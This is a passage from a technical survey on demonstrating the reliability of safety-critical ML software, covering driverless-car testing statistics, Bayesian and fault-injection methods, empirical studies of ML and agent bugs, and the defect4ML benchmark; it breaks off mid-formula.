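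They also calculated what someone with no prior knowledge of a system can infer from a failure-free run. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the next billion. Other ways of representing ignorance would change these numbers somewhat, but not enough to make surviving a billion hours likely.

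Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to driverless cars. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, a distance that assumes no deaths. If the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. They concluded that companies could not use test driving alone to show, before release, that the cars were safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries.

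Part of this is now out of date. At its recent pace of four million miles a week, Waymo covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, though the 8.8 billion miles would still take it about 40 years. It also drives these miles as a commercial service and with many versions of the software, so they aren't a test of one finished product before release.

The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the money available and the other evidence. Readers sometimes take the 1993 papers to have set a fixed limit, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their look back after 20 years. Most attempts to demonstrate more than the arithmetic allows try to make better use of the other evidence.

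### Starting from prior evidence

An assessor usually has some knowledge of a system before testing it, such as simulation results, proofs about parts of the software or experience with similar products. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify one, and when a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior they chose.

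Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the prior beliefs she can defend, for example a probability θ that the failure rate is no worse than an engineering target ε. Many prior distributions fit that statement, so the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

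For a failure-free test, the least favourable prior is simple. It puts probability θ exactly at the target ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above the rate p that the assessor hopes to rule out. Good systems are then only as good as promised, and bad ones are as hard as possible to tell from acceptable ones. After n miles without a death, the probability that the rate is p or lower is at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

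Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

Let p be the human death rate and ε a target 100 times lower. With θ = 0.9 and c = 0.95, the required test distance is 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million that the classical calculation gives, because the test only has to raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. With θ = 0.1, the required distance is 476 million miles.

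The 90% prior confidence itself needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on a relatively simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, that contains no ML and can be verified by conventional means. Another possible basis is a developer's record. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the assessor began with no knowledge of its success rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would therefore justify 90%. But confirming that all eight products met a target 100 times better than human driving would take far more miles than the prior was supposed to save.

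The method requires many more miles than a flat prior when the evidence is unfavourable. After 43 deaths, showing a death rate 20% below the human one would take 79 billion miles with the 90% prior, compared with 6.4 billion with an ordinary flat prior. The gap arises because the assessor's optimism applied only to a very low rate, which 43 deaths discredit.

An old version's safety record supports a new version only to the extent that the assessor is confident the new one is at least as safe. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if the assessor is 99% sure the new version is at least as safe, it needs another 19 million failure-free miles to support the same claim. If she is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did.

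Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that an assessor may underestimate how many further successes are needed to restore confidence in a classifier after one failure if the log records only that it failed, and not how. A classifier can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, as SMIRK did with its missed pedestrians and ghost braking. Suppose the assessor separates the two kinds of failure but can't rule out that good classifiers only ever raise false alarms. In the worst case, one miss then proves that this classifier is not a good one, and no number of later successes can restore confidence in it. If she can show that even good classifiers make some mistakes of both kinds, further successes can restore confidence. In one example this took about 10 trillion of them, roughly a thousand times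 as many as when the two kinds of failure were not separated.

They also examined the assumption that outcomes are independent. If that assumption is in any doubt, a very long failure-free run eventually lowers the worst-case confidence, because the car may have driven only in easy conditions.

### Proxies, simulation and redundancy

Crashes and injuries happen far more often than deaths, so assessors can measure them with a few million miles of driving. Estimating deaths from injuries is harder. The ratio between the two is fairly well known for human drivers, but it may not apply to driverless cars, which have a different mix of crashes. Disengagements, the occasions when a test driver takes over from the software, are an even weaker proxy because a company can reduce them without improving safety by telling its drivers to wait longer. Zhao and colleagues accept the trend in disengagements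 as a planning tool but reject it as a basis for safety claims.

Simulation makes very long tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this but note that the main doubt is then about the simulator and the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output was right. Three billion simulated hours without failure put an upper bound on the failure rate only in the simulator. If there is a 2% chance that the simulator omits a hazard that makes the real rate unacceptable, no number of simulated hours can give more than 98% confidence that the real rate is acceptable. Testers can save time by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then weighting the results back down, but they need to know how often those situations really occur.

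Butler and Finelli show that the benefit of redundancy depends heavily on whether the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three programs written by separate teams decide each output by majority vote, and each fails with probability p = 10⁻⁶ per input. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about 3p², or 3 in a trillion. For a system that runs once a second, that gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, but without independence the figure could be as high as 1%. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every version. For example, two pedestrian detectors trained on images of upright people would probably both miss a person sitting on the road.

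Measuring the rate of joint failures directly again requires the original long test. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that using diverse versions brings some gain over a single one, but multiplying the versions' separate failure rates does not give a trustworthy joint failure rate.

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which the probabilities for two channels can legitimately be multiplied, and *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter, explains why engineers can do this with plain arithmetic. One channel is complex, and the other is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. The pair can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel is perfect doesn't depend on how hard a particular input is. If the complex channel fails on one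 demand in 10,000 and the simple one has a 1% chance of containing any fault, the pair fails on at most one demand in a million. This approach suits a plain emergency stop better than a second neural network, since nobody expects a pedestrian detector to be perfect.

### Weighting by the operational profile

All these calculations use a single failure rate, although an ML component may perform well in sunshine and badly in fog. An assessor can divide the possible inputs into cells, estimate the misclassification rate mᵢ in each cell, and weight it by qᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in that cell. The overall rate is the sum of qᵢmᵢ over all cells.

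Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, make the cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They rely on the observation that images with different labels in real collections are always some minimum distance apart in pixel values. They estimate each qᵢ by fitting a smooth distribution to existing data, and each mᵢ by drawing random inputs from the cell and counting mistakes. They carry the uncertainty in both estimates through to the total. If a cell contains data with two different labels, they assume that the model always fails there.

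In their worked example, Zhao and colleagues use points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. A photograph has thousands of dimensions instead of two, so almost every cell would be empty. For an empty cell, they take the model's own most common answer as the correct label, which is reasonable only if the model does better than chance there. That assumption fails where a detector has a blind spot, and the method would count the detector's consistent mistakes as correct answers. They acknowledge both the lack of labelled data and the problem of scale. A longer paper, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), adds a framework for breaking a safety target for the whole system into requirements for its components.

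They also warn that developers often collect similar numbers of training examples for each class, so the data may not match the operational profile. An invented example with three cells shows how much this mismatch can matter.

| Cell | Detector A misses | Detector B misses | Share of test images | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.1% | 0.5% | 90% | 70% |
| Rain or night | 1% | 1% | 9% | 20% |
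| Fog | 20% | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| Total for A | | | 0.38% | 2.27% |
| Total for B | | | 0.59% | 1.05% |

Detector A scores better than detector B on the test images. But on a foggy coast, A's miss rate for pedestrians is six times its rate on the test images and more than twice B's, even though neither detector has changed. Collecting another million test images in the same proportions would make the estimated miss rates more precise, but they would still be wrong for the foggy coast.

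*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses much coarser cells, called situations, such as combinations of weather and time of day. For each situation, the method keeps a running estimate of the component's performance and a measure of how little evidence supports that estimate. When the car's situation is uncertain, the method divides each new observation among the possible situations. For example, if a failure occurs when the weather is judged 80% likely to be rainy and 20% likely to be dry, it counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

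A test of the method used an object detector and 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. The detector found 65.3% of the 24,650 labelled people over all conditions, 65.0% in clear daylight and 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22 people (exact 95% interval 8% to 45%), which the method turns into an estimate of 25% because it starts from a uniform prior. The fog sample is tiny, and people in the same image are not really independent observations, but the pooled figure does not show this possible problem at all.

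When Herd and colleagues weighted the situations and summed them, they necessarily got 65.3% again, because they took the weights from the same images. The uncertainty was about 21 times larger than in the pooled estimate, which is more realistic, but correcting the average would require a profile from the roads where the car will drive. The results also depend on choosing the situations well. For example, dividing the images by weather will not reveal that the detector fails on people who are sitting down.

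### What a faultload score can mean

Fault injection avoids the long wait for faults to occur naturally. It estimates the coverage factor c, the proportion of faults the system handles correctly. With a fault rate φ, the residual failure rate is φ(1 − c). If a fault arises once per 1,000 hours and the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the system may mishandle only one fault in a million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 million injected faults, all handled correctly. A computer can run that many injections, but testing the system for the 3 billion hours needed without fault injection is impractical.

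Published faultloads are much smaller. Suppose that a system handles 99 out of 100 injected faults. The obvious estimate of the miss rate, 1 − c, is 1%. To find the upper 95% bound, one looks for the miss rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)¹⁰⁰ + 100m(1 − m)⁹⁹ = 0.05.

The solution is m ≈ 4.7%. With one fault per 1,000 hours, the system could fail as often as once per 21,000 hours instead of once per 100,000. Even a score of 100 out of 100 leaves an upper bound of about 3%.

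The bound holds only if the injected faults are a random sample of the faults that will occur in use, and hardly any faultload is. Suppose 95 of the 100 injected faults are crashed processes, all of which the system handles, and 5 are corrupted sensor readings, of which it handles 4. The score is 99%. If half of the real faults are corrupted readings, and the system mishandles a fifth of those, the true miss rate is 10%, more than twice the supposed upper bound. A larger faultload with the same mixture would bring the bound down towards 1%, further from the true rate. Near-copies are a different problem, because 100 variations on ten basic faults provide much less evidence than 100 separate faults.

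The formula also requires a value for φ, which no injection experiment can provide. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler advise engineers to design systems whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities they cannot measure accurately. Engineers often cannot measure a coverage factor accurately when it is very close to 1. Neither φ nor c accounts for functional insufficiencies, because these may leave no fault to inject.

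Scores for debugging tools normally count every bug equally, even though some bugs cause far more failures than others. If one of ten bugs causes 90% of the failures, a tool that finds only the other nine scores 90% but removes just 10% of the failures, far fewer than a tool that finds only the first bug and scores 10%. This matters in practice because many real faults cause an error only once in thousands of years. Estimating reliability from a benchmark score therefore requires knowing how often each bug causes a failure in use.

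### Estimating how many faults remain

Artificial faults can also help estimate how many real ones a program contains. In fault seeding, which Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in the early 1970s, one person plants known faults in a program and others test it without knowing where those faults are. The share of planted faults the testers find gives an estimate of the share of real faults they find.

Suppose someone plants 100 faults in a program, and testers find 40 of them along with 20 real ones. If the testers also found 40% of the real faults, the program began with 20/0.4 = 50 real faults, and 30 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and checking what fraction of the next catch is marked.

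The estimate assumes that planted and real faults are equally easy to find. Let r be the ratio between the two chances of detection. The number of real faults is then

N = r × (real faults found) × (faults planted) / (planted faults found).

If the planted faults are twice as easy to find as the real ones, r is 2. The testers have then found only 20% of the real faults, so the program began with 100 and 80 remain. If the planted faults are only half as easy to find, the program began with 25 and 5 remain. The same test results can therefore mean 5 remaining faults or 80. Chance matters less here because the uncertainty in a detection rate of 40 out of 100 would by itself move the estimate of 50 initial faults only to between about 40 and 66.

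Even a correct count of the remaining faults doesn't give a failure rate. Thirty faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years would together cause one about every 170 years, while a single fault in a common situation might cause one every week. The value of r also has to come from separate studies that compare artificial faults with real ones, because testers could calculate it from their own results only if they already knew how many real faults there were.

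## Surveys of the bugs that developers report

A faultload can be representative only of some larger population of faults. For program faults, and to a lesser extent data faults, most knowledge of that population comes from programmers' records. Programmers report and fix bugs on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and ask for help on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer forum. Since 2018, several research teams have searched both sites for ML bugs.

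### From a search to a count

Researchers usually start with projects that use a popular ML framework, drop the unpopular and dormant ones, and search the rest for words such as "fix", "error" and "bug". The search returns bug reports, saved code changes (commits), and proposed changes that others can review (pull requests). Two or more people then read a sample and label each bug with its type, cause and symptom.

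Surveys of reported bugs must discard much of what their searches return. In *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) started from 447,948 repositories and ended with 40 ML-based systems. They read 386 reports and pull requests from these systems that had a word like "bug" in the title or tags. Of these, 158 were users' questions, automatic messages, or problems that nobody could reproduce, rather than real bugs.

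Surveys often sample just under 400 items because 385 are enough to estimate any share of a large collection to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence. For a share p and a random sample of n items, the 95% margin is about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which is widest at p = ½. This margin covers only random sampling error among the items the search found, and it grows when items drop out. With 228 real bugs left, the margin in the 2023 study is 6.5 points.

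Researchers check their labels with a statistic called kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of items and chance would give 60%, κ is 0.5. First attempts tend to go badly. Morovati and colleagues scored 0.45 on the basic question of whether an item was an ML bug, a non-ML bug or no bug at all. After two meetings they labelled the same 40 items again and scored 0.90. The later score shows that the raters had learned to apply one convention consistently, but another team could agree on a different convention and score just as well.

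### The first surveys

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs*, examined 175 bugs in programs built on TensorFlow, Google's ML framework. They took 87 from Stack Overflow and 88 from 11 GitHub projects, and reproduced 151. About 64% of the bugs caused an error or crash, 23% gave poor results, and 5% made the program run slowly or never finish. The rest had no known symptom.

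One of the bugs was in a tutorial program by a TensorFlow expert. The program ran well on its original data, where the fault stayed dormant, but on another dataset it crashed after about 8,000 rounds of training. It calculated y log ŷ, where y is the correct answer and ŷ is the model's prediction. When y was 0 and ŷ shrank towards 0, this became 0 × log 0, which is undefined. The error message pointed to a different line. Adding a tiny constant to ŷ fixed the bug.

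New versions of TensorFlow that broke older programs caused 36 of the 88 GitHub bugs, but only 8 of the 87 on Stack Overflow. Misuse of TensorFlow's functions caused 6 on GitHub and 27 on Stack Overflow, presumably because people confused by a function ask for help before they publish their code.

*A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) covered five frameworks. It found 415 bugs in 2,716 Stack Overflow posts and 555 in 500 GitHub commits. On Stack Overflow, "data bugs" were the most common type, at 26%, and more than 66% of all bugs crashed the program. The study's data bugs include code that reads or prepares data wrongly, so the category differs slightly from data faults. In one example, the fix changed a single line in a function that read image files, so the bug was a program fault.

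They also concluded that the two sites show similar patterns, because they found no statistically significant difference for ten of the eleven bug types. But each test compared only five percentages with five others, too few to detect even a large gap. For TensorFlow, data bugs made up 30% of the Stack Overflow sample and none of the GitHub sample, while framework changes caused 9% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 58% on GitHub.

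### The Humbatova taxonomy

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, combined written records with interviews. Of the 100 bug-fixing items they checked from GitHub, 97 concerned ordinary programming mistakes rather than deep learning, the branch of ML that uses many-layered neural networks. They therefore kept only items containing at least one of 105 relevant words, such as "layer" or "tensor". They labelled 1,059 items, 477 from Stack Overflow and 582 from GitHub, and found 149 that described an identifiable deep-learning fault.

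They then interviewed ten researchers and ten practitioners for an average of 37 minutes each. The interviews supplied another 226 mentions of faults, or 60% of the final total of 375. The team sorted these into 92 types under five top-level categories. (A tensor is an array of numbers, and an API is the set of functions that a framework offers to programmers.)

| Category | Example fault | Main source of evidence |
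|---|---|---|
| Model | A network with twice as many layers as it needed, which performed worse than the smaller version | Interviews |
| Tensors and inputs | Data loaded with the channels first instead of last, which produced no error message | Stack Overflow and GitHub |
| Training | Wrong labels in the training data | Interviews, by four to one |
| GPU usage | A reference to the wrong graphics processor | Stack Overflow and GitHub, with one interview mention |
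| API | A missing call to a framework function | Stack Overflow and GitHub only |

The interviews added the most information about training data. "Not enough training data" came up 14 times in interviews and never in the written records, since few people would report a shortage of data as a bug. However, the interviewers asked directly about training data, model structure and hardware, among other topics, so the number of mentions partly reflects their questions.

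Humbatova and colleagues then surveyed 21 other developers. Of the 15 kinds of fault in the survey, 13 had been encountered by at least half of the respondents. Training-data problems were the most common. 95% of respondents had encountered them, and 61% of those called them critical. Only 24% had encountered a missing, redundant or wrong layer.

The taxonomy became a common reference. For example, *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) uses it to label the faults in existing benchmarks. But the taxonomy deliberately excludes some faults that stop ML programs from working. Humbatova and colleagues treated bugs caused by framework changes as ordinary programming bugs and left them out, although such bugs were the largest group in the 2018 TensorFlow study.

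### ML bugs and other bugs in the same systems

Of the 228 real bugs in the 2023 study, 109 (48%) affected ML components. Morovati and colleagues compare this share with an outside estimate that ML components take about 10% of development time, and conclude that ML components are more error-prone. The comparison is weak because nobody measured development time in these 40 systems. The share also varied greatly by framework, from 23% in the TensorFlow and Keras samples combined to 72% in the PyTorch sample, so a different choice of projects could easily have changed the overall percentage.

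The definition of a fault matters even more. Humbatova and colleagues counted only faults specific to deep learning, and their check found that 3 in 100 bug-fixing items qualified. The 2023 study counted anything that impaired an ML component, including a problem with a server channel outside the component. Both figures can be right, but a benchmark builder who wants a realistic mixture of faults has to decide which definition to use.

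ML bugs took more commits, more changed lines and more people to fix than non-ML bugs. The largest of these differences, in commits, had an effect size of 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every ML bug took more commits than every non-ML bug. Neither the time from report to closure nor the developers' experience differed significantly. Teams merged 14% of the fixes for ML bugs without review, compared with 38% of the fixes for non-ML bugs. Reviewers ask for changes, so more frequent review may explain some of the extra commits.

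The older categories were also becoming outdated. About 72% of the ML bugs fitted none of the nine specific causes that Islam and colleagues had used. Nine bugs fell outside Humbatova and colleagues' five categories, and most of these nine arose in saving, loading, deploying or running a finished model, which are the stages closest to the user in a safety-critical product.

### Driving software and robots

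Autoware and Baidu's Apollo are open-source driving systems, so outsiders can study their code. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examined 16,851 commits and classified 499 bugs by 13 causes, 20 symptoms and 18 kinds of component. A larger successor, *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,331 bug fixes, 338 from Apollo and 993 from Autoware.

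Chen and colleagues sorted the fixes by what they changed, and a fix could get more than one label.

| What the fix changed | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Path and speed planning | 22.9% |
| Flow of data between parts of the program | 13.6% |
| Configuration and environment | 7.3% |
| Integration of modules | 6.5% |
| Documentation | 4.5% |
| Interpretation of sensor data | 2.3% |
| Prediction of hazards and traffic | 0.9% |

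These categories do not separate ML code from other code. The two closest to ML, sensor interpretation and prediction, add up to 3.2%. ML code's share could be lower, because some of the code in those two categories uses no trained model, or higher, because a fix to a neural network's input code might count as data flow. Either way, most of the recorded repairs seem to concern conventional software.

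This does not show that the ML parts are reliable, because a survey of code repairs can miss functional insufficiencies, which explain most of the accidents and recalls described earlier. Chen and colleagues included only pull requests that changed a single file and mentioned a word such as "bug" or "fix". If a detector misses people who are sitting down, its developers may collect more images, retrain it and release new weights without recording a bug.

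Another study, by Tang and colleagues, looked at openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that relies heavily on a neural network. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that they found 235 bugs and divided them into five classes. The interface with different car models accounted for 31% and planning and control for 26%. Neural-network, hardware and user-interface bugs made up the remaining 43%, so the neural network's share must be smaller than that.

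One openpilot problem shows how hard such sorting can be. Its driving models learned from recorded paths, which the developers reconstructed partly from motion-sensor readings. As the devices warmed up, their sensors drifted in much the same direction. This skewed the training targets, and the models learned the bias. The problem began in hardware and became a data fault, and the developers corrected it with better positioning software.

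For robots more generally, *ROBUST* (2024) collects 221 bugs in the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for robot software. Zampetti et al. (2022) built on Garcia and colleagues' categories to classify bugs in open-source systems that control physical equipment, and cite the drone autopilot PX4 among their examples. Both help with robot software as a whole, but most of it contains no trained model. Makers of medical devices seldom publish their code or bug trackers, so researchers can learn little about bugs in those devices this way.

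### Training frameworks and AI agents

Newer surveys cover the layers of software that large language models have introduced. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examines 308 fixed bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, which spread the training and running of a model over many processors. A single bug in one of these frameworks can affect many models.

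Crashes, wrong behaviour and failed builds were the most common symptoms. Many causes were familiar, such as wrong settings and misused functions, but others arise only when processors share the work, such as communication failures between them. In one case, Colossal-AI kept loading the same prompts instead of new ones. The program ran normally, but the model received far less varied prompts than its developers intended.

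About 48% of the bugs needed a change of ten lines or fewer. Finding which lines to change can still take a lot of computing time, because some failures appear only at full scale. Training BLOOM, a language model built with two of these frameworks combined, used 384 processors for three and a half months.

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied bugs in agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and uses tools such as databases and web browsers. They gathered 13,602 reports and pull requests from 40 projects, using the language model GPT-4.1 to filter out items that were not bugs. In a test on 68 items, the filter kept 97% of the real bugs but classified only 83% of all items correctly. Since about two-thirds of the items in a hand-checked sample were real bugs, roughly a fifth of the items the filter kept were probably not bugs.

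The researchers then analysed a sample of 385 by hand and derived 34 types of fault in four groups.

| Group | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | A required library that does not run on Windows |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | An agent that does not stop when it should |
| Context and memory | 67 | A crash when a function returns nothing instead of the expected pair of values |
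| Tools and integration | 62 | A database query with an unsupported argument |

The largest group contained 155 faults of a kind any programmer would recognise, including 72 that involved software dependencies or installation. Only 24 faults in the sample showed up as odd behaviour by the agent, such as repeating steps or ignoring its assigned role.

Shah and colleagues also asked 145 practitioners to rate the relevance of the fault types. The average rating was 3.97 out of 5, and 84% of respondents said the list broadly matched their experience. This supports the categories, but relevance ratings are weak evidence of how often a fault occurs. One respondent pointed to a gap, saying that in many failures "the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong". Such output passes every format check, and often no line of code caused the error.

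### Why the counts are not rates

Faults that crash a program are easier to notice than silent ones, so they are overrepresented in bug reports. If half of all faults were silent, and developers reported 90% of the crashing faults but only 20% of the silent ones, silent faults would make up 18% of the reports. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so the published shares can't be corrected for this bias. Morovati and colleagues found that 39% of ML bugs caused incorrect behaviour without a crash, against 12% in the 2019 study. They suggest that growing use of ML may explain the rise, but the earlier figure came from Stack Overflow and theirs from GitHub.

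Stack Overflow is also biased towards beginners. Humbatova and colleagues interviewed four of the site's leading answerers of ML questions, who agreed that the questions do not fully represent the problems of real projects. One described the site and industrial work as "two worlds, completely different worlds". Zhang and colleagues deliberately included novices' questions, which makes sense for studying how people learn TensorFlow but makes the questions less suitable for choosing which faults to use in a test of medical software.

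Record-keeping habits also affect the counts. The 2025 framework study included only closed reports that were labelled "bug" and linked to an accepted fix. It counted 168 bugs for DeepSpeed and 9 for Megatron-LM, probably more because of how the two teams file reports than because of the quality of their code. Release-process errors appeared only in Colossal-AI, because DeepSpeed's developers file them under another label.

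Even a complete list of bugs would lack the measure of exposure that a failure rate needs. Autoware has 993 fixes to Apollo's 338, but it also accepts more work from outside contributors, so the difference does not mean that it is a third as reliable. The counts also do not measure how much harm a bug does. Chen and colleagues suggest judging severity by symptoms, and rank a software crash above a display error. But in a car, a software crash that triggers a safe stop may do less harm than a slightly wrong steering path.

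Benchmarks of real bugs, including defect4ML, draw on the same public records and so have the same gaps. The surveys are useful for choosing which fault types to include in a faultload, especially where interviews and written records agree, but they are a poor guide to how common each type should be. Wrong training labels came up 12 times in Humbatova and colleagues' interviews and once in their 1,059 written items, so a faultload that copied the written proportions would contain almost no labelling faults.

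## The defect4ML benchmark of real bugs

Morovati and colleagues built defect4ML by taking 100 bugs from these public records and packaging each one so that others could run it. They released a preprint in 2022 and the journal version in 2023.

### Models in ordinary software

The best-known collection of this kind for ordinary software is Defects4J, which Just, Jalali and Ernst published in 2014 for research on testing Java programs. Its first release held 357 bugs from five open-source programs. Each bug comes with the versions of the program immediately before and after the repair, and at least one test that fails on the buggy version and passes on the repaired one. Just and colleagues removed unrelated edits from each repair, because programmers often make other changes while fixing a bug. A researcher can run a debugging tool on the buggy version and know which lines it should identify.

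Similar collections exist for C (ManyBugs) and Python (BugsInPy). Morovati and colleagues call any such set of real bugs a faultload benchmark. Their usage is narrower than DBench's, since the faults in DBench-OLTP were mistakes the experimenters made on purpose.

ML researchers also had bug sets, but few were easy to run. The largest, Denchmark (2021), lists 4,577 bug reports from 193 GitHub projects in several programming languages. It does not separate ML bugs from the rest, and it gives too little information to trigger them. Wardat and colleagues had published 40 bugs to test their own debugging tool, DeepLocalize. The surveys by Zhang, Islam, Humbatova and their colleagues came with data files, but many of the bugs needed obsolete versions of Python. In Islam and colleagues' file, 32 bugs involved two abandoned frameworks, Theano and Torch. Morovati and colleagues fairly point out that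 the survey files were supporting material and nobody had offered them as benchmarks.

### Choosing the bugs

They looked for bugs in five earlier sets and in new searches of GitHub and Stack Overflow.

| Stage | GitHub | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Initial search | 51,151 TensorFlow and 30,387 Keras projects | About 88,000 questions |
| First filter | 255,752 commits that mention a fix | About 33,400 questions with an accepted answer |
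| Second filter | 64,789 commits that also mention ML | None |
| New items read by hand | 1,264 | 798 |
| Items read from earlier sets | 513 | 498 |
| Bugs kept | 62 | 38 |

The researchers searched GitHub for Python projects that mention TensorFlow or Keras, a simpler framework that usually runs on top of TensorFlow. They set no minimum popularity for projects because they wanted bugs from beginners as well as experts. They kept commits whose messages contained both a word such as "fix" or "crash" and a word connected with ML, such as "loss" or "layer". They then read randomly chosen commits until they had enough bugs.

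Morovati and colleagues calculated how many Stack Overflow posts a random sample would need, 376 for TensorFlow and 374 for Keras, but then took the highest-scoring posts and later added 48 at random. The usual margin of error therefore doesn't apply, and the selection favours difficulties that many users share.

The exclusion rules removed most of the items the researchers read. The rules excluded items that used Python older than 3.6 or a different framework, items not described in English, and bugs whose cause lay outside ML. An item also had to come with its data and enough information about its dependencies, the other software packages it needs. Exact versions matter because about 26% of TensorFlow's operations changed between versions 1.10 and 2.0. Few GitHub projects list their dependencies completely, so the researchers worked some of them out from dates. For example, a commit made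 before 5 March 2018 cannot have used Keras 2.1.5, which came out on 6 March. The rules excluded all 169 bugs in Humbatova and colleagues' file.

Two raters first judged which of 100 GitHub commits were ML bugs and reached a kappa of 0.55. After two meetings, they judged the same commits again and reached 0.90. For the rest, one author made the decisions and another checked them, with a kappa of 0.86. If the checker could see the first author's decisions, 0.86 probably overstates how well two people would agree when working separately.

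defect4ML kept 62 of 1,777 GitHub items (3.5%) and 38 of 1,296 Stack Overflow posts (2.9%). (The paper's introduction gives 5.3% and 3.34%, which match an earlier count of 75 out of 1,423 and 25 out of 750.) The real share of reported ML bugs that people can reproduce is probably higher than this yield, although Morovati and colleagues present the two as the same. Some bugs were rejected because the program would not compile or the bug did not appear under the conditions in the commit message. But the rules also excluded bugs in Theano programs, even those that were easy to reproduce, and some of the items were not bugs at all. The yield is a better guide to the work needed to build such a benchmark, which was about 29 GitHub items or 34 posts read for each bug kept.

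### What the collection contains

Morovati and colleagues sorted the bugs with Humbatova and colleagues' taxonomy and covered 30 of its types, about a third.

| Kind of bug | Example | GitHub | Stack Overflow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Wrong loss function, the formula that scores a model's mistakes | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| Model | Missing layer | 18 | 11 | 29 |
| API | Call to a function that the framework has retired | 14 | 7 | 21 |
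| Tensors and inputs | Input data in the wrong shape | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| GPU usage | None in the collection | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the bugs, 77 come from Keras programs and 23 from TensorFlow programs. Bugs in tensors and inputs make up 29% of the Stack Overflow entries but 5% of those from GitHub. An array of the wrong shape usually stops a program the first time it runs, so people presumably ask about it before they save their code to a public project. The benchmark's overall mix of bug types therefore depends on how many bugs were taken from each site, which reflects how the researchers searched more than how often bugs occur in use.

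The groups are also small. Even if the 14 bugs in tensors and inputs were a random sample of all such bugs, a tool that found 7 of them would have an exact 95% confidence interval of 23% to 77% for its success rate.

Each entry contains the program before and after the fix, an exact list of packages, the data, a test case, and a configuration file with the Python version and the steps that trigger the bug. Users run each program in its own virtual environment, an isolated installation of Python, because entries need different versions of the same packages. Morovati and colleagues posted the collection as a 2.9 GB archive in September 2023.

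The Stack Overflow entries needed more reconstruction. A post usually contains only a fragment of code, so the researchers completed the program with default settings. If the post did not identify its data, they tried a well-known public dataset and kept the bug only if the same cause or symptom appeared. Users reported these bugs, but the researchers wrote part of the code that a debugging tool examines.

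### Tests for programs that vary from run to run

The tests in defect4ML check whether a result falls within a range, whereas a test for an ordinary program can require one exact answer. A test that required a newly trained model to have an accuracy of exactly 91.3% would fail at random. The tests measure the symptom described in the original report. In bug 92, for instance, a user asked how to fix low accuracy, so the test compares the accuracy of the buggy and fixed versions.

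When a bug showed up only in accuracy, Morovati and colleagues usually ran the buggy and fixed versions about ten times each and used the averages. They did so because earlier research had found that such versions tend to reach similar accuracy unless the bug causes a crash or a hang.

A short calculation shows what ten runs can detect. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between one run of each version then has a standard deviation of √2 σ, or about 1.41σ. For averages of n runs it is

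√(2/n) σ,

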